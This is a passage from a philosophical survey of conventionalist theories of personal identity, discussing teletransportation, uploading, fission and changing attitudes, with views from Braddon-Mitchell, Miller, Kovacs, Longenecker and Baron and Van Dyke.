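### Up to us, but not chosen

Even if Phyllida's attitudes are what would make the machine fatal, she probably could not save herself by deciding to feel differently, because people cannot usually want or dread things at will. A nervous passenger may know that flying is safe and still be unable to look forward to the flight. So on this view, Phyllida's survival is up to her only in the sense that it depends on what she is like.

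The word "convention" can mislead here because philosophers often follow David Lewis in defining a convention as a practice that people need to coordinate but could coordinate just as well in another way, like driving on the left. Self-concern isn't much like that. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2004), in *How to be a Conventional Person*, suggest that evolution may have built its basic forms into the brain, since apes show some concern for their own futures and squirrels store nuts for winter. They think we remain flexible in how we extend self-concern to situations our ancestors never met, such as a machine that separates mental continuity from bodily continuity. Even in those situations, people may care intensely about how they extend it.

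Other people can influence a person's attitudes without their own attitudes counting towards whether she survives. If Phyllida grew up in a town where everybody travelled by teletransporter, she would probably look forward to arriving. Her neighbours would have caused that attitude, but on Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's private form of conativism, only her own attitudes would count.

### What attitudes could change

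Philosophers who agree that a person's attitudes help settle whether she survives disagree about how. According to strong conventionalism, attitudes help create persons or determine how long they last. According to weak conventionalism, how long a thing lasts doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and attitudes only determine which thing a person refers to when she says "I".

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller defend the strong version in *How to be a Conventional Person*. They compare a person to a nation, which consists of land and people together with practices such as making laws and guarding borders. If the practices disappeared, the land and the people would remain, but there would be no nation. Similarly, they argue, a person consists of a conscious being together with certain practices, above all concern for her own future. Many of these practices are part of the being's own psychology. If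 it lost all of them, a conscious human organism would remain, but no person. In ordinary life nobody notices this, because nearly everyone cares about whoever will have both their body and their mind. People notice the practices only when someone has to choose between the two.

Kovacs (2020), in *Diachronic Self-making*, defends a weak version based on beliefs. He assumes that any portions of matter, at any times, make up an object. Suppose a scientist removes your cerebrum and leaves the rest of your body alive. Before the operation, your body's matter made up two objects. One, Thinker, continues afterwards as the detached cerebrum, and the other, Breather, continues as the mindless body. Both exist whatever you believe, but your beliefs about yourself determine which of them is you.

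More exactly, on Kovacs's view, you are the candidate that makes the largest consistent set of your "I"-beliefs true, with central beliefs counting for more than ones you would readily give up. These include beliefs about your past and future, such as "I was once a toddler", and beliefs about what would kill you. The match must not be accidental. Suppose a man has a paranoid belief that a scientist implanted his earlier memories, and so thinks he came into existence twenty years ago. He has misread his evidence, so his belief does not make him a twenty-year-old. But if he accepts that his memories are normal and holds, on philosophical grounds, that the child in them was someone else, then he is right, which Kovacs admits is puzzling.

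Kovacs thinks "I" works like "now". If it has rained on and off all day, someone can truthfully say "It's raining now" during a dry moment, because what she means by "now" helps determine how long a period she is talking about. His theory also explains how people know which of the overlapping objects they are. All the objects in your chair share the thought "I was once a child", and the thought is true because in every case it is about you.

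The theory has surprising results in cases of fission. Suppose a medical student divides into two people, one of whom becomes a doctor while the other drops out and becomes an unsuccessful artist. Kovacs says that if the student seriously and reasonably believed she would become a doctor, she survives as the doctor, even if she never knew she would divide. By the same reasoning, a student who seriously and reasonably expected to drop out would survive as the artist. For Dave, whose harmless scan produced both BioDave and DigiDave, this would settle which man he is, which the psychological view could not do. But it seems odd that he should be whichever man better fulfils his expectations, when both remember having them.

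Kovacs's theory uses "I"-beliefs to settle what "I" refers to, but Braddon-Mitchell and Miller doubt that beliefs alone can do this. Until the reference is settled, it is unclear what those beliefs are about. They think dispositions to imagine and to care must supply the missing content, which would make the theory very close to their own. *Conventionalism about Persons and Reflexive Reference* (2024) proposes a different restriction, that attitudes help determine what "I" refers to only in some contexts. In others, "I" refers to whoever is thinking, and that thinker's survival doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

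### Saying "I'll survive" without stating a fact

All these theories assume that claims about survival are true or false. Miller (2024), in *Personal-identity non-cognitivism*, rejects that assumption. Some philosophers think "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing rather than describing it. Miller gives a similar account of claims about survival. When Martha says "I would survive teletransportation", she expresses a readiness to treat the experiences of the woman on Mars as her own and to care about that woman the way people care about their own futures. When she says "You would survive", she expresses a readiness to attribute those later experiences to her friend, and to care about whoever arrives because she cares about her friend now.

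Miller's 2024 theory is easy to confuse with conativism because both connect survival with caring. Conativism holds that Phyllida's attitudes make it true that the machine would kill her. On Miller's theory, Phyllida expresses her attitudes when she says "It would kill me", and nothing makes that sentence true.

Miller supports the theory with a dispute between two friends. Freddie tells Annie that she will survive teletransportation, and Annie denies it. If a linguist proved that "same person" in English refers to psychological continuity, that would give Annie no reason to stop being afraid. If a metaphysician proved that psychological continuity really is the same-person relation, she could reply that what she cares about must be something else. If no discovery would give either of them a reason to feel differently, it is hard to see what fact they could be arguing about. Miller thinks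 they are trying to make their attitudes agree. Freddie wants to travel with Annie, and he feels uncomfortable greeting the arriving woman as his friend when Annie has refused in advance to regard that woman as herself, much as he would if he ignored someone's wishes for her funeral.

That plausibly explains why such arguments go on, but it explains less convincingly what people do with their conclusions. A lawyer might reason that if Dave survived, he still owns his flat, and that since he did survive, he still owns it. The argument looks valid, but it is hard to explain why if its second step is neither true nor false. Critics raised this problem long ago for the corresponding theory of morality, and Miller assumes that one of the existing solutions will carry over. Some of those solutions allow that sentences like "Dave survived" can be true in a thin sense, which would make her theory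 closer to its rivals than it first appears.

### Thinking does not make it so

Realists find this hard to believe. Merricks asks who honestly fears "death by paradigm shift". Olson says we can't prolong someone's life by changing our concepts, because our thoughts "don't have magical powers".

Olson turns this into an argument by imagining a teletransporter that takes Jane apart. We say that she has ceased to exist, which is correct by our conventions. Visitors from a place where people treat the machine as ordinary transport watch the same event and say that she has survived, which is correct by theirs. These statements contradict each other, so anyone who thinks both are true must restate them so that they don't conflict. Olson finds three ways of doing this and thinks each has drawbacks.

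A conventionalist could deny that there are any people, as someone might say that there are no armies, only soldiers under a common command. Canadians and Americans could then have different rules for when an army is the same one without either being wrong. But she would have to explain how there can be thoughts without anyone thinking them. She could also say that Jane survives by one standard and not by another, as a woman may be tall in one country and not in the next. But if the woman who arrives is asleep in a hotel, either Jane is in that bed or she is not, unless there is no such thing as simply being the same individual. Finally, the conventionalist could say that there were two Janes all along, one who ends in the machine and one who goes on, and that we are talking about the first while the visitors are talking about the second.

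Private conativism avoids this contradiction because Jane, rather than we or the visitors, settles what happens to her. But Olson's underlying worry remains. Suppose an accident destroys a man's mind but leaves his body alive, and he cared only about psychological continuity. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller are tempted to say that he died but would have survived if he had cared about bodily continuity. They can deny that this is magic, because the same body would be lying in the same hospital bed either way. His attitudes would only have changed whether that body's later stages counted as his. But someone who fears death usually wants more than for something that will exist anyway to count as her.

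Merricks argues that if conventionalists say attitudes only select among things that already exist, they have accepted realism, because each of those things lasts as long as it does regardless of convention. If they want persistence itself to depend on convention, they must make existence depend on it too, because if neither Jane's existing on Monday nor her existing on Tuesday depended on convention, her existing on both days could not depend on it either. But if existence depended on convention, persons would be conventional constructs, like nations. Merricks thinks it is obvious that wherever there is a conscious, fully developed human organism, there is someone like you or me, whatever the conventions are.

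In *How to be a Conventional Person*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reply directly, accepting that persons are constructs but denying that being a conscious organism is enough to be a person. They say a law declaring that brown-haired people were not persons would not make them disappear, because these people would go on planning and caring about their futures. But if these people somehow lost all such attitudes, they would no longer be persons. They might still be like us in being conscious primates, but not in the respects that matter to us.

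This reply works better as an account of the word "person" than as an answer to Merricks, who deliberately avoided that word and asked whether one of us would exist. If a brain injury took away all of a woman's concern for her future but left her conscious and in pain, the 2004 theory would imply that there was no longer a person in her bed. Yet if she knew beforehand what was coming, she would surely be right to dread the pain as hers. On the 2020 theory, her dread could help to make it hers, which is more believable. But that theory avoids the difficulty by moving towards the weak version. The stages and the relations between them exist whatever anyone's attitudes are, and attitudes determine only which relation counts.

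Weak conventionalism avoids the objection almost entirely. Kovacs accepts that nothing begins or ends because of what people believe, so Merricks is right to call him a realist about persisting things, but this doesn't refute him. He chooses the third of Olson's options, and his account of "I" answers Olson's worry that nobody could know which of the people in the chair she is.

This still leaves many overlapping thinkers, which raises a moral problem. Suppose you spend a dull year learning a language for a job abroad. Some of the beings that share your body this year will be gone before the job starts, so they do the work and get nothing for it. If they think and feel as you do, it is hard to say why their interests don't count. Johnston now believes that problems of this kind make ordinary ethical life incoherent, and they led him to give up the kind of theory he had helped start. He also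 objects that, on Kovacs's view, the number of people who exist today could depend on what someone comes to believe tomorrow. Kovacs can answer that tomorrow's beliefs only change what "I" refers to, since all the overlapping beings exist in any case. He acknowledges the moral problem but leaves it for another occasion.

Miller's non-cognitivism also avoids the objection that thinking a claim is true doesn't make it true, because it holds that claims about survival can't be true in the first place. But it implies that the sister who welcomes the upload home is no more correct than the sister who plans a funeral, even if Dave spent years looking forward to his life as an upload. Kovacs can say that Dave was right to expect to survive, provided the upload is continuous enough with him. On Kovacs's view, when Dave said "I" before the scan, he was already referring to something that would continue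 in the computer. If he had expected to die, the same upload would have woken up with the same memories, but his "I" would have referred to something that ended with his brain.

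## Whose attitudes count: the person's, the community's or the judge's?

If Dave's expectations help make the upload him, his sisters may wonder why their own attitudes don't count too. Private conventionalists think that only the person's attitudes settle what she survives, while public conventionalists give her community a crucial role. Miller has proposed a third answer, assessor-relative conativism, on which a claim about survival is true or false relative to the attitudes of whoever is judging it. *Conventionalist Accounts of Personal Identity Over Time* separates the choice between private and public attitudes from the question of whether the truth can vary with the judge.

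### Leaving it to the person

One of Kovacs's arguments for the private view starts from the idea that we generally credit people with beliefs that would make their behaviour reasonable. Suppose a woman dreads any pain that her cerebrum will feel after surgeons remove it, but doesn't mind what happens to the rest of her body. Her dread makes sense if her word "I" refers to something that goes where the cerebrum goes, so Kovacs concludes that it does.

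He sees that a critic could use this reasoning against him. If everyone who talks to her uses "you" for something that stays with the body, and they vastly outnumber her, perhaps we should interpret the words so that what they say is true. He replies that when we call someone "you", we mean to pick out whatever she picks out with "I", but when she says "I", she isn't deferring to what we call "you". If you discovered that you had been talking to the exoskeleton of an insect-sized alien who controls it from inside, you should start using "you" for the alien, but the alien need not start using "I" for the exoskeleton.

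Braddon-Mitchell and Miller argue instead from what people care about. They imagine a man who thinks he would be gone if his body were alive without a mind, and who would then want his organs to go to other people. An accident puts him in a persistent vegetative state, but his family keep the body alive, visit it and read to it. On Schechtman's Person Life View he has survived, because the social side of his life continues. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller find it unpalatable that his survival should depend so little on his own concerns, even those he would keep after careful reflection. They accept that "same person" has another sense, which depends on how other people treat him, and that his family may be right in that sense. But they think that, in the sense that matters when someone deliberates about his own future, his own attitudes settle whether he survives.

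A simpler thought, that the person's own life is at stake, probably attracts more people to the private view. If Phyllida fears the teletransporter and a friend assures her it is harmless, it seems wrong for the friend's attitudes to settle whether it kills her. Longenecker (2022), in *Community-Made Selves*, considers this the best argument for the private view, but he rejects it. He imagines telling his mother that he is about to use a teletransporter. She knows that whoever comes back will love her and provide for her as he does, but she believes that her son will be dead. This would affect her profoundly, so if attitudes count because well-being is at stake, hers should count too.

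That reply is weaker than it looks, because a private conventionalist can say that only the person whose existence is at stake has authority over the answer. That person is the son, whereas his mother stands to lose someone she loves. Longenecker has a stronger objection to the alien example. We change what we call "you" because we discover that the shell is only a vehicle, like a car with a driver in it. We would make the same change whatever the alien believed about itself, so the example doesn't show that we defer to anyone's self-conception.

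### Longenecker's case for the community

Longenecker's own argument begins with Orin, who grew up in a community where people regard teletransportation as death. At thirty he moves to a place where everyone treats it as fast travel. When people there find him unconscious, they send him to hospital by teletransporter, as is customary. The man who wakes up believes that Orin is dead and that he is a new person, and he takes the name Jurgen. He tells his friend Seika that he is less than a year old and never went to school, and she thinks he has a strange sense of humour.

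When Seika understands, she could start using "you" for someone who began to exist in the hospital. But she could also explain that when she asks how old Jurgen is, she is asking about someone who survived the journey. Longenecker thinks that her explanation would give Jurgen a reason to change what he means by "I", just as his would give her a reason to change what she means by "you". In general, someone who reveals how she uses a word is inviting others to use it the same way, and neither side has the final say, so they have to negotiate. Jurgen can point out that he isn't used to talking her way, and Seika can reply that everyone he lives among talks her way and that he should stop telling employers he never went to school.

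The same thing happens with ordinary ambiguous words. To an American, "I had tea" implies a drink, but to a British speaker it can mean a light meal. Two friends might settle on one meaning, or agree to interpret each question as the asker means it. Under the second arrangement, if Seika asked Jurgen whether he had ever eaten sushi, he would truthfully answer yes even if only Orin had. But if he asked her the same question, she would have to ignore everything she ate before her last teletransportation.

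Sometimes people don't know that they disagree. Suppose Seika moves to the community Orin came from and signs a year's lease. She knows that people there take a name on a contract to refer to someone who would not survive teletransportation. She takes hers to refer to someone who would, but keeps quiet. Three months later she teletransports, and the landlord gives the flat to somebody else. Longenecker thinks the landlord is within his rights, because a speaker who knows how her listener understands "I", and doesn't correct him, is bound by his understanding. Similarly, a Canadian who rents a room in America for "400 dollars" could not insist afterwards that she had meant Canadian dollars. If neither party had good reason to suspect that the other meant something different, as when a Canadian and an American agree on a rent in "dollars" in Kenya, Longenecker thinks there is no definite fact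 about what the word referred to.

These examples are persuasive about contracts and conversation, but they show less about survival. A landlord could write a lease that ended whenever the tenant teletransported, and enforce it without anyone thinking she had died. If Jurgen gives in, he can truthfully tell Seika that he is over thirty, but the negotiation has changed only what he is talking about when he talks to her. Longenecker accepts that when someone talks to herself and there is no conflict, "I" follows her own attitudes, and a traveller lying awake the night before her journey is talking to herself. His other suggestion, developed in *Conventionalism about Persons and Reflexive Reference*, is that in such moments "I" refers to whoever is thinking. In that case nobody's attitudes settle the matter, whether the traveller's or the community's.

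A bolder public conventionalist could say that the community settles whether a person survives, not only what words mean. But then a woman's neighbours could end her life by changing their opinions, which Merricks finds incredible. Longenecker points out that Johnston's earlier theory seems to need the private view for a similar reason. If good people survive death through their concern for others, it would be unjust for a good person to be denied survival because she had bad neighbours.

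### The uploaded husband

Suppose technicians destructively upload a man called Hugh. He expected to wake up in the computer and spent his last weeks planning what he would do there. His wife, Nora, nursed him through a long illness, and her love and concern are directed at his body. She buries it and grieves. The upload is conscious, remembers their marriage and asks her to visit, but she replies that her husband is dead. A court has to decide whether the upload still owns Hugh's half of their house. Everyone agrees on what happened to Hugh's brain and what the upload remembers.

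| | Hugh's claim that he survived | Nora's claim that he died | The court's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private view | True | False | He survived, whatever the court's own attitudes |
| Public view | True if the community's practices follow psychological continuity | True if they follow the body | The community's practices supply the answer |
| Assessor-relative view | True relative to Hugh's attitudes | True relative to Nora's attitudes | The answer is relative to the attitudes that the court applies |

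On the private view, Hugh's attitudes make it true for everyone, including Nora and the judge, that he survived. On the public view, his expectations alone count for little. If uploads in his town keep their property, answer for their old crimes and go on seeing their friends, then he survived, even if Nora mourns him. If the town issues death certificates and treats uploads as memorials, then he died. If its practices point both ways, a public conventionalist may have to say that there is no definite answer. Neither view allows Hugh and Nora to both be right when they disagree about the same claim.

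Miller's third view does allow this. On that view, "Hugh survived the scan" is true relative to a judge if and only if the relation that organises the judge's attitudes links Hugh before the scan to someone after it. Hugh's attitudes follow psychological continuity, which links him to the upload, while Nora's follow bodily continuity, which links him only to a corpse. Each can also truthfully say that the other's belief is false, because each judges by his or her own attitudes.

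Miller also finds it attractive to recognise a public sense of survival, for questions about property and legal responsibility, as well as the private sense that concerns husbands and wives. The court would then judge by its community's attitudes. A judge who shared Nora's attitudes might still have to rule that Hugh survived in the sense the law uses, while privately believing that he had died.

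### Why a wife's attitudes might count

Philosophers of personal identity have written mostly about self-concern, but people also keep track of one another. A supervisor expects the fifth chapter of a thesis from whoever she takes to be the student who wrote the first four. A man plotting against an enemy has to decide which future person is that enemy. Miller argues that a theory of survival should make sense of these attitudes as well as the ones people have towards themselves.

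Nora could base her concern for Hugh on what he cares about in his own case or on what she cares about in hers. On the private view, only the first makes sense once she knows his attitudes. Her grief would be understandable, but she should try to get over it, like someone who is too afraid to climb a ladder she knows is safe. Miller sees no reason to accept this. Nora's well-being depends on whether Hugh has survived, perhaps as much as his does, and her way of caring about him need not be mistaken.

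Public conventionalism counts Nora's attitudes only as a tiny part of what everyone in the community thinks, and gives them no extra weight because she was married to Hugh. Alternatively, "survive" could have one sense fixed by Hugh's concern for himself and another fixed by Nora's concern for him. Both could then speak the truth, but they would be making different claims. Once Nora learned this, she would have to admit that Hugh had survived in one sense and died in another. Miller thinks she ought then to feel torn, but she doesn't. On the assessor-relative view, husband and wife are disputing a single claim, which seems closer to what such a quarrel would be like.

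Miller also argues from the case of a baby whose attitudes are too undeveloped to follow any particular relation. The baby is ill, and doctors offer one treatment that would preserve its mental but not its bodily continuity, and another that would do the reverse. On the private view, there may be no fact about which treatment the baby would survive, so facts about survival give its parents no reason to choose either. If both parents care about psychological continuity, the assessor-relative view gives them a decisive reason to choose the first. But this works only because Miller has made the parents agree. If the father cared about bodily continuity instead, each parent would have a decisive reason to choose the treatment that, by the other's attitudes, would kill their child.

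A private conventionalist can also reply to the argument from grief that Nora has lost a great deal even if Hugh survived. She can no longer hold him or sleep beside him, and the body she cared for is buried. Those losses would justify her grief without implying that he died in any sense. But they can't justify her refusal to speak to the upload as Hugh, so the case for Miller's view depends on whether that refusal is a mistake.

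### No answer for everyone

The main drawback of the assessor-relative view is that it gives no answer that everyone has to accept. When a friend tells Nora that Hugh survived, the claim is true only relative to attitudes like the friend's, so he isn't telling her something she has missed. The same is true of a doctor or an AI system that tells her so.

It also becomes harder to say what people should do. Suppose that, before any talk of uploading, Hugh had fallen into a coma, and an operation could save his body but would erase all his memories and character. By Nora's attitudes he would survive it, and by his own he would not. We normally expect the facts about whether a patient will survive an operation, and how well his life would go afterwards, to help settle whether he should have it, but here those facts support opposite answers.

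Miller suggests that someone who decides on another person's behalf can judge by that person's attitudes. If Jenny likes Vegemite and Herbert doesn't, Jenny shouldn't give it to Herbert for lunch just because "Vegemite is tasty" is true relative to her. By this rule, Nora should refuse the operation. But Miller allows that Nora might also take her own attitudes into account, and that such cases may end in a complicated negotiation. She thinks these decisions ought to be difficult, so it is no objection to her theory that it leaves them difficult.

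This is reasonable, but it uses an ethical principle to settle what people expected a theory of survival to settle. If Nora should always choose by Hugh's attitudes, he has in practice the authority that private conventionalists wanted to give him. If she doesn't always have to, the theory doesn't determine how far she may follow her own attitudes instead.

### Two uploads, one past

Copies make the question harder because those who disagree share a past. Suppose technicians destructively scan a woman called Irene and start two identical uploads at the same moment, one in Oslo and one in Lima. Each insists that she is Irene and that the other is only a copy.

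On Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's view, the same-person relation isn't numerical identity, so Irene can have two continuers. If she cared about psychological continuity, she survives as both uploads. Each upload is then right to claim Irene's past but has no good reason to deny it to the other, because whatever supports one claim, such as the memories, the character or the scan itself, supports the other too. If the Oslo upload cares only about continuity that doesn't branch, both claims fail.

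On Kovacs's theory, both uploads can be right about themselves for a different reason. Each one's "I" refers to a different long-lived object, and both objects include Irene's life before the scan. If each also uses the name "Irene" for the object that includes herself, even their denials may be true. But then they don't contradict each other, though they think they do, and Irene's bank still doesn't know whose account it is. Extending Longenecker's treatment of the lease would help the bank if Irene knew the bank's rules about copies when she opened the account.

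The assessor-relative view allows a real disagreement between the uploads only if they come to care about different things. Suppose the Oslo upload goes home to Irene's family and comes to think that Irene is whoever shares the family's life. The Lima upload then isn't Irene relative to the Oslo upload's attitudes, but she is Irene relative to her own, because she still identifies Irene by memory and character.

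Kovacs thinks Irene's earlier beliefs can often settle which successor she is, as with his student who survives as a doctor and not as an artist. The beliefs must rest on serious plans and not daydreams, but they need not favour the successor with the better memory. He imagines a woman of nearly 140 who has long planned to let doctors study her body for the benefit of humanity. She divides, and one successor gets new organs and decades more life, while the other falls into a vegetative state and becomes the doctors' subject. Kovacs says she survives as the second, with whom she has no psychological link. If both successors fit a person's earlier beliefs equally well, it is indeterminate which one she is, but he expects this to be rare because even a minor belief can decide the matter.

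So if Irene firmly planned to go back to her family in Oslo, she survives as the Oslo upload. But this only determines what Irene was referring to when she said "I" before the scan. The Lima upload remembers making the same plan, and her own "I" still refers to someone who existed then. She can accept everything Kovacs says about Irene's words and still claim Irene's past.

### What a second successor changes

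Parfit used fission to argue that identity isn't what matters in survival. *The Fission Argument for the Unimportance of Identity Cannot Be Correct* (Noonan 2024) argues that no version of his argument can succeed. *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario?* (Muñoz-Corcuera 2024) traces Noonan's case to two principles: that a person can't cease to exist merely because of how she is related to something else, and that if she would survive certain changes to herself in one situation, she would survive the same changes in any other. On these principles, if Irene would have survived as the Oslo upload had it been the only one, starting another in Lima can't have prevented that.

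Noonan also holds that identity is what matters and that both successors have what matters. Muñoz-Corcuera points out that Noonan can hold all of this only if there were at least two people in Irene's body before the scan. Lewis accepted that result, but few people would want to. Muñoz-Corcuera prefers to deny that both successors would have what matters. He wants his own future to include holidays with his wife, time with his children, his university post and walks through the city without being recognised. If he divided, it is unclear which successor would have the post, how his family would cope, or whether either could go out unrecognised. If one successor moved to Australia, the one who stayed might keep this life, but the other would lose it.

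This lets conventionalists answer an objection from Bernard Williams, who argued that identity could not have the moral importance we give it if it depended on an arbitrary convention. He thought the existence of another successor was too trivial a fact to decide whether someone had survived. Muñoz-Corcuera replies that it isn't trivial on a view like Schechtman's. Two successors can't simply carry on one person's life among other people, so a convention that takes account of this disruption isn't arbitrary.

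The reply deals well with Dave's harmless scan. If BioDave goes home to his job and friends while DigiDave sits unused on a disk, nothing has disrupted Dave's life, so there is no reason to say the scan ended it. The reply works less well if people become used to copies. Employers might pay both successors and families might welcome both, so each could have nearly everything on Muñoz-Corcuera's list. His answer also leaves out the fear of pain. Someone who expects one successor to wake in agony wants to know whether she will feel it, and learning that she may lose her job would not reassure her.

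The reply also doesn't help when a person breaks a tie by herself. Suppose Irene has no plans that favour either city, but sincerely looks forward to waking in Oslo and feels nothing about waking in Lima. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's rationality condition doesn't seem to exclude this attitude, since the Oslo upload is conscious. So it seems they must accept that Irene survives only in Oslo, although the two uploads are exactly alike and no shared life explains the difference. The Lima upload would wake with the same attitudes, and if she kept them, she would have to conclude that she had never been Irene.

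## Which attitudes count when a person's view of survival changes?

Most of the people in these cases have settled attitudes toward the scanner or the teletransporter, but attitudes can change. A woman who once thought a machine would kill her may later step into it happily. If her attitudes help determine whether she survives, it matters which ones count. Conventionalists call a change in her attitudes "transfiguration" when it alters which events she can survive, and they disagree about what it does to her.

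### Six months' notice

In *Animal Interrupted*, Baron and Van Dyke (2014) describe a woman (called Audrey in a fuller version of the story) whose concern for her future follows her body, so she thinks teletransportation would kill her. She learns that the government will relocate her by teletransporter in six months. She spends those months coming to care only about psychological continuity, and when the day arrives she steps into the machine expecting to survive.

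People can't usually change such feelings at will, but Audrey has six months to try. The problem would be the same if new friends had changed her feelings without her trying.

A realist would say that the six months changed Audrey's mood but not what the machine does to her. Conventionalists have given two other answers. In 1989, Johnston proposed that we judge by the attitudes a person has when she undergoes the event. By this rule, Audrey survives. If she had still cared about her body when she stepped in, she would have died and someone new would have stepped out. Johnston thought that the same person usually considers the new attitudes, adopts them and enjoys the results.

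Braddon-Mitchell and West (2001), in *Temporal phase pluralism*, defend a rule of equal perspectives, on which no moment in Audrey's life has more authority than any other. Miller has also supported this rule. Judged by the attitudes Audrey had when the notice came, the machine kills her, but judged by those she has when she steps in, it doesn't. Both verdicts are correct because they concern different people. Braddon-Mitchell and West hold that Audrey's change in attitude literally results in a second person. One person consists of the stages linked by bodily continuity, and the other of the stages linked by psychological continuity.

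Suppose the notice comes in January and the journey is in July.

| Period | What Audrey's concern follows | Rule of the moment | Rule of equal perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth to January | Her body | One person | Two people who share every stage |
| January to July | Her body, then her mental life | The same person | The same two people, still sharing every stage |
| In the machine | Her mental life | She survives | One person ends and the other survives |
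| After July | Her mental life | The same person | One person |

The second person began at Audrey's birth because the changed Audrey still thinks of that childhood as her own. If she had disowned everything before the change, the second person would have begun in the spring.

In their later work, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller consider other ways of counting people. They suggest that a person might be a series of stages seen from the point of view of one of them. Audrey's body would then hold as many people as there are points of view in the series, though nearly all of these people would agree about nearly everything. Alternatively, everyone linked to Audrey by concern in either direction could count as part of one large person. That would bring the number back to one, but it would make the woman on the new planet the same person as January's Audrey, who does not regard that woman as her future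 self. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller find this option less attractive, partly because it weakens the connection between being the same person and what people care about.

### Why the moment of the event?

Counting only Audrey's attitudes at the moment she uses the machine gives a single answer, but it is hard to justify choosing that moment. The woman who arrives remembers believing that the machine would kill her, and now thinks she was wrong. Audrey in January would say that the woman who arrives is mistaken. Braddon-Mitchell and West think it would be arbitrary to side with either of them, or with Audrey as she stands in the machine.

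A small change to the story strengthens their objection. Suppose Audrey has looked forward to the journey for months, but her old terror returns as the door closes, and for one minute she cares only about her body. The woman who arrives is glad to be there and thinks the panic was silly. The rule of the moment implies that Audrey died because of that minute.

There is a less arbitrary argument for the same rule. Audrey's attitudes each day might settle only who she is the next day, and the next day's attitudes who she is the day after. Her July attitudes would then decide who steps out of the machine because that step comes in July. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reject this kind of chain as a general rule, since it could connect Audrey in January to someone who, by her January attitudes, isn't her to any degree. They make an exception only if Audrey is content in January to let her later attitudes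 decide, because the chain then holds by her January attitudes too. Many people probably trust their later selves in this way about careers or friendships. It is less clear that someone who thinks a machine will kill her would trust a later self who no longer minds using it.

The rule also revives Olson's objection that we can't prolong a life by changing how we think. Officials will send Audrey through the machine whatever she does, yet the rule implies that she has saved her life by working on her feelings for six months. From her point of view in January, a pill that took away her fear would seem to do her as much good.

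### Deciding without knowing who is deciding

The rule of equal perspectives avoids these difficulties, but Baron and Van Dyke argue that it leaves Audrey unable to make a rational choice. In January she wants to know whether changing her attitudes would be best for her. If she changes them, her present stage belongs both to someone who ends in the machine and to someone who goes on. If she doesn't, it may belong only to the one who ends. So what "I" refers to when she asks "What should I do?" depends on her decision, and she can't know whose interests to consider until she has made it.

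Braddon-Mitchell and West accept this result and count it in their favour, because it explains why such choices seem so hard. Baron and Van Dyke consider it a problem, and they use Pascal's Wager to show why. Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on God, since a believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses little if God doesn't. People can't believe at will, so he advised doubters to go to church and live as believers do until belief came. Baron and Van Dyke argue that this would transfigure an atheist who expects death to be the end, because she would come to regard someone living after her death as herself. The rule of equal perspectives would then imply that neither accepting nor refusing the wager is rational for her. Philosophers disagree about which she should do, but they generally assume that one of the two is rational.

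The wager is a doubtful example. An atheist may already think that she would survive if God raised her, but not believe that God exists. If she converted, she would change her mind about what will happen, but her concern for her future would still follow the same relation. The argument works only if the atheist thinks that even a resurrected woman with all her memories would be somebody else.

In Audrey's case, the person who ends in the machine will end there whether or not Audrey changes, so the change takes little from that person except effort. The two people's interests conflict more sharply when the journey is optional. Miller, in *Prudence and Person-stages*, imagines a woman called Maggie who thinks teletransportation is death. The manufacturers offer her two weeks of therapy that is guaranteed to make her care about psychological continuity instead of bodily continuity. If she takes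 it and then travels, the person who depends on her body loses decades of life. If she refuses, she never gets to use a fast and safe means of transport. On the rule of equal perspectives, there seems to be no fact about whether the therapy is good for Maggie.

### Three ways out

Baron and Van Dyke consider whether the trouble comes from thinking of people as series of stages. If Audrey is instead wholly present at every moment of her life, she has no stages for anyone else to share. But both verdicts about the machine are still supposed to be correct, and a single Audrey cannot both survive it and not survive it. A defender of equal perspectives must therefore say that two people were in the same place in January, thinking the same thoughts, and that only one of them could survive the journey. "I" could refer to either, so the difficulty returns. It comes from giving the perspectives equal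 authority, and it arises whether or not people are series of stages.

Braddon-Mitchell and West suggest changing what "I" refers to. In a decision like Audrey's, it might refer only to the short run of stages that does the deliberating. These stages would choose which longer life to belong to, much as someone chooses a club. This removes any doubt about who is deciding, but Braddon-Mitchell and West admit that the picture is lonely, since on it "we act, not as a person, but as a fragment".

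Baron and Van Dyke object that the fragment will be long gone when the benefits arrive. Someone who accepts Pascal's Wager as a fragment can join a life with an infinite reward, but the fragment itself gets only the finite good of belonging to that life. The objection seems right. When a woman starts a pension, her present stages won't collect it, but they act for a person who will. But in Audrey's case, the fragment was introduced because there was no definite person for it to act for.

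The last proposal is that some changes are so extreme that the resulting person did not exist at the time of the decision. Baron and Van Dyke imagine Adam, who grew up in a strict town where people regard the teletransporter with horror and would mourn a convert as dead. He converts anyway, moves to a planet of zealous fellow converts and regards none of his earlier life as his own. Only Adam existed when he made the decision, so "I" clearly referred to him. But Baron and Van Dyke conclude that he stopped existing when he converted, before he reached the machine. He could make a rational decision only because one of the options would end his existence, an outcome he did not want.

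Adam dies before the machine destroys his body only if he also cared about something the conversion took away, such as his loyalty to the town. If he cared only about his body, the convert with the same body would still be Adam until the machine destroyed it. Most conversions are also milder than Adam's. Baron and Van Dyke contrast a militant atheist, whose whole life would have to change, with a man who was raised as a Catholic and has kept most of the habits and morals but not the belief in God. His later self would still recognise him, so the reply that the earlier person died at the conversion would not help him.

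They add that extreme changes could make a choice undecidable even under the rule of the moment, because a person may not know beforehand whether a conversion will be so thorough that it amounts to a kind of suicide. But patients can decide rationally whether to have an operation without knowing whether it will kill them, and uncertainty about a risk is easier to handle than having no fact about whose risk it is.

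### Discounting, or taking one's own side

Miller tries to make such decisions rational in two ways. In the first, she accepts that there is no fact about whether Maggie will exist after the journey, and proposes that Maggie should give partial weight to what happens then. Suppose Maggie can spend 1,000 units of well-being all at once, either before or after the journey. Miller tentatively suggests discounting the later units by half, as if Maggie had an even chance of surviving. They would then be worth 500 to her, so she should spend them before she travels unless waiting would more than double their number.

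This lets Maggie do the calculation, but it is hard to see where the one half comes from. She isn't uncertain about anything, since she knows exactly what the machine does and what she will care about afterwards. Miller gives each of the two candidates for who Maggie is an equal share, but does not claim that this is the correct rate. Miller also notes the irony that conventionalists who wanted to treat every stage's perspective equally would now be treating some stages' well-being as worth less.

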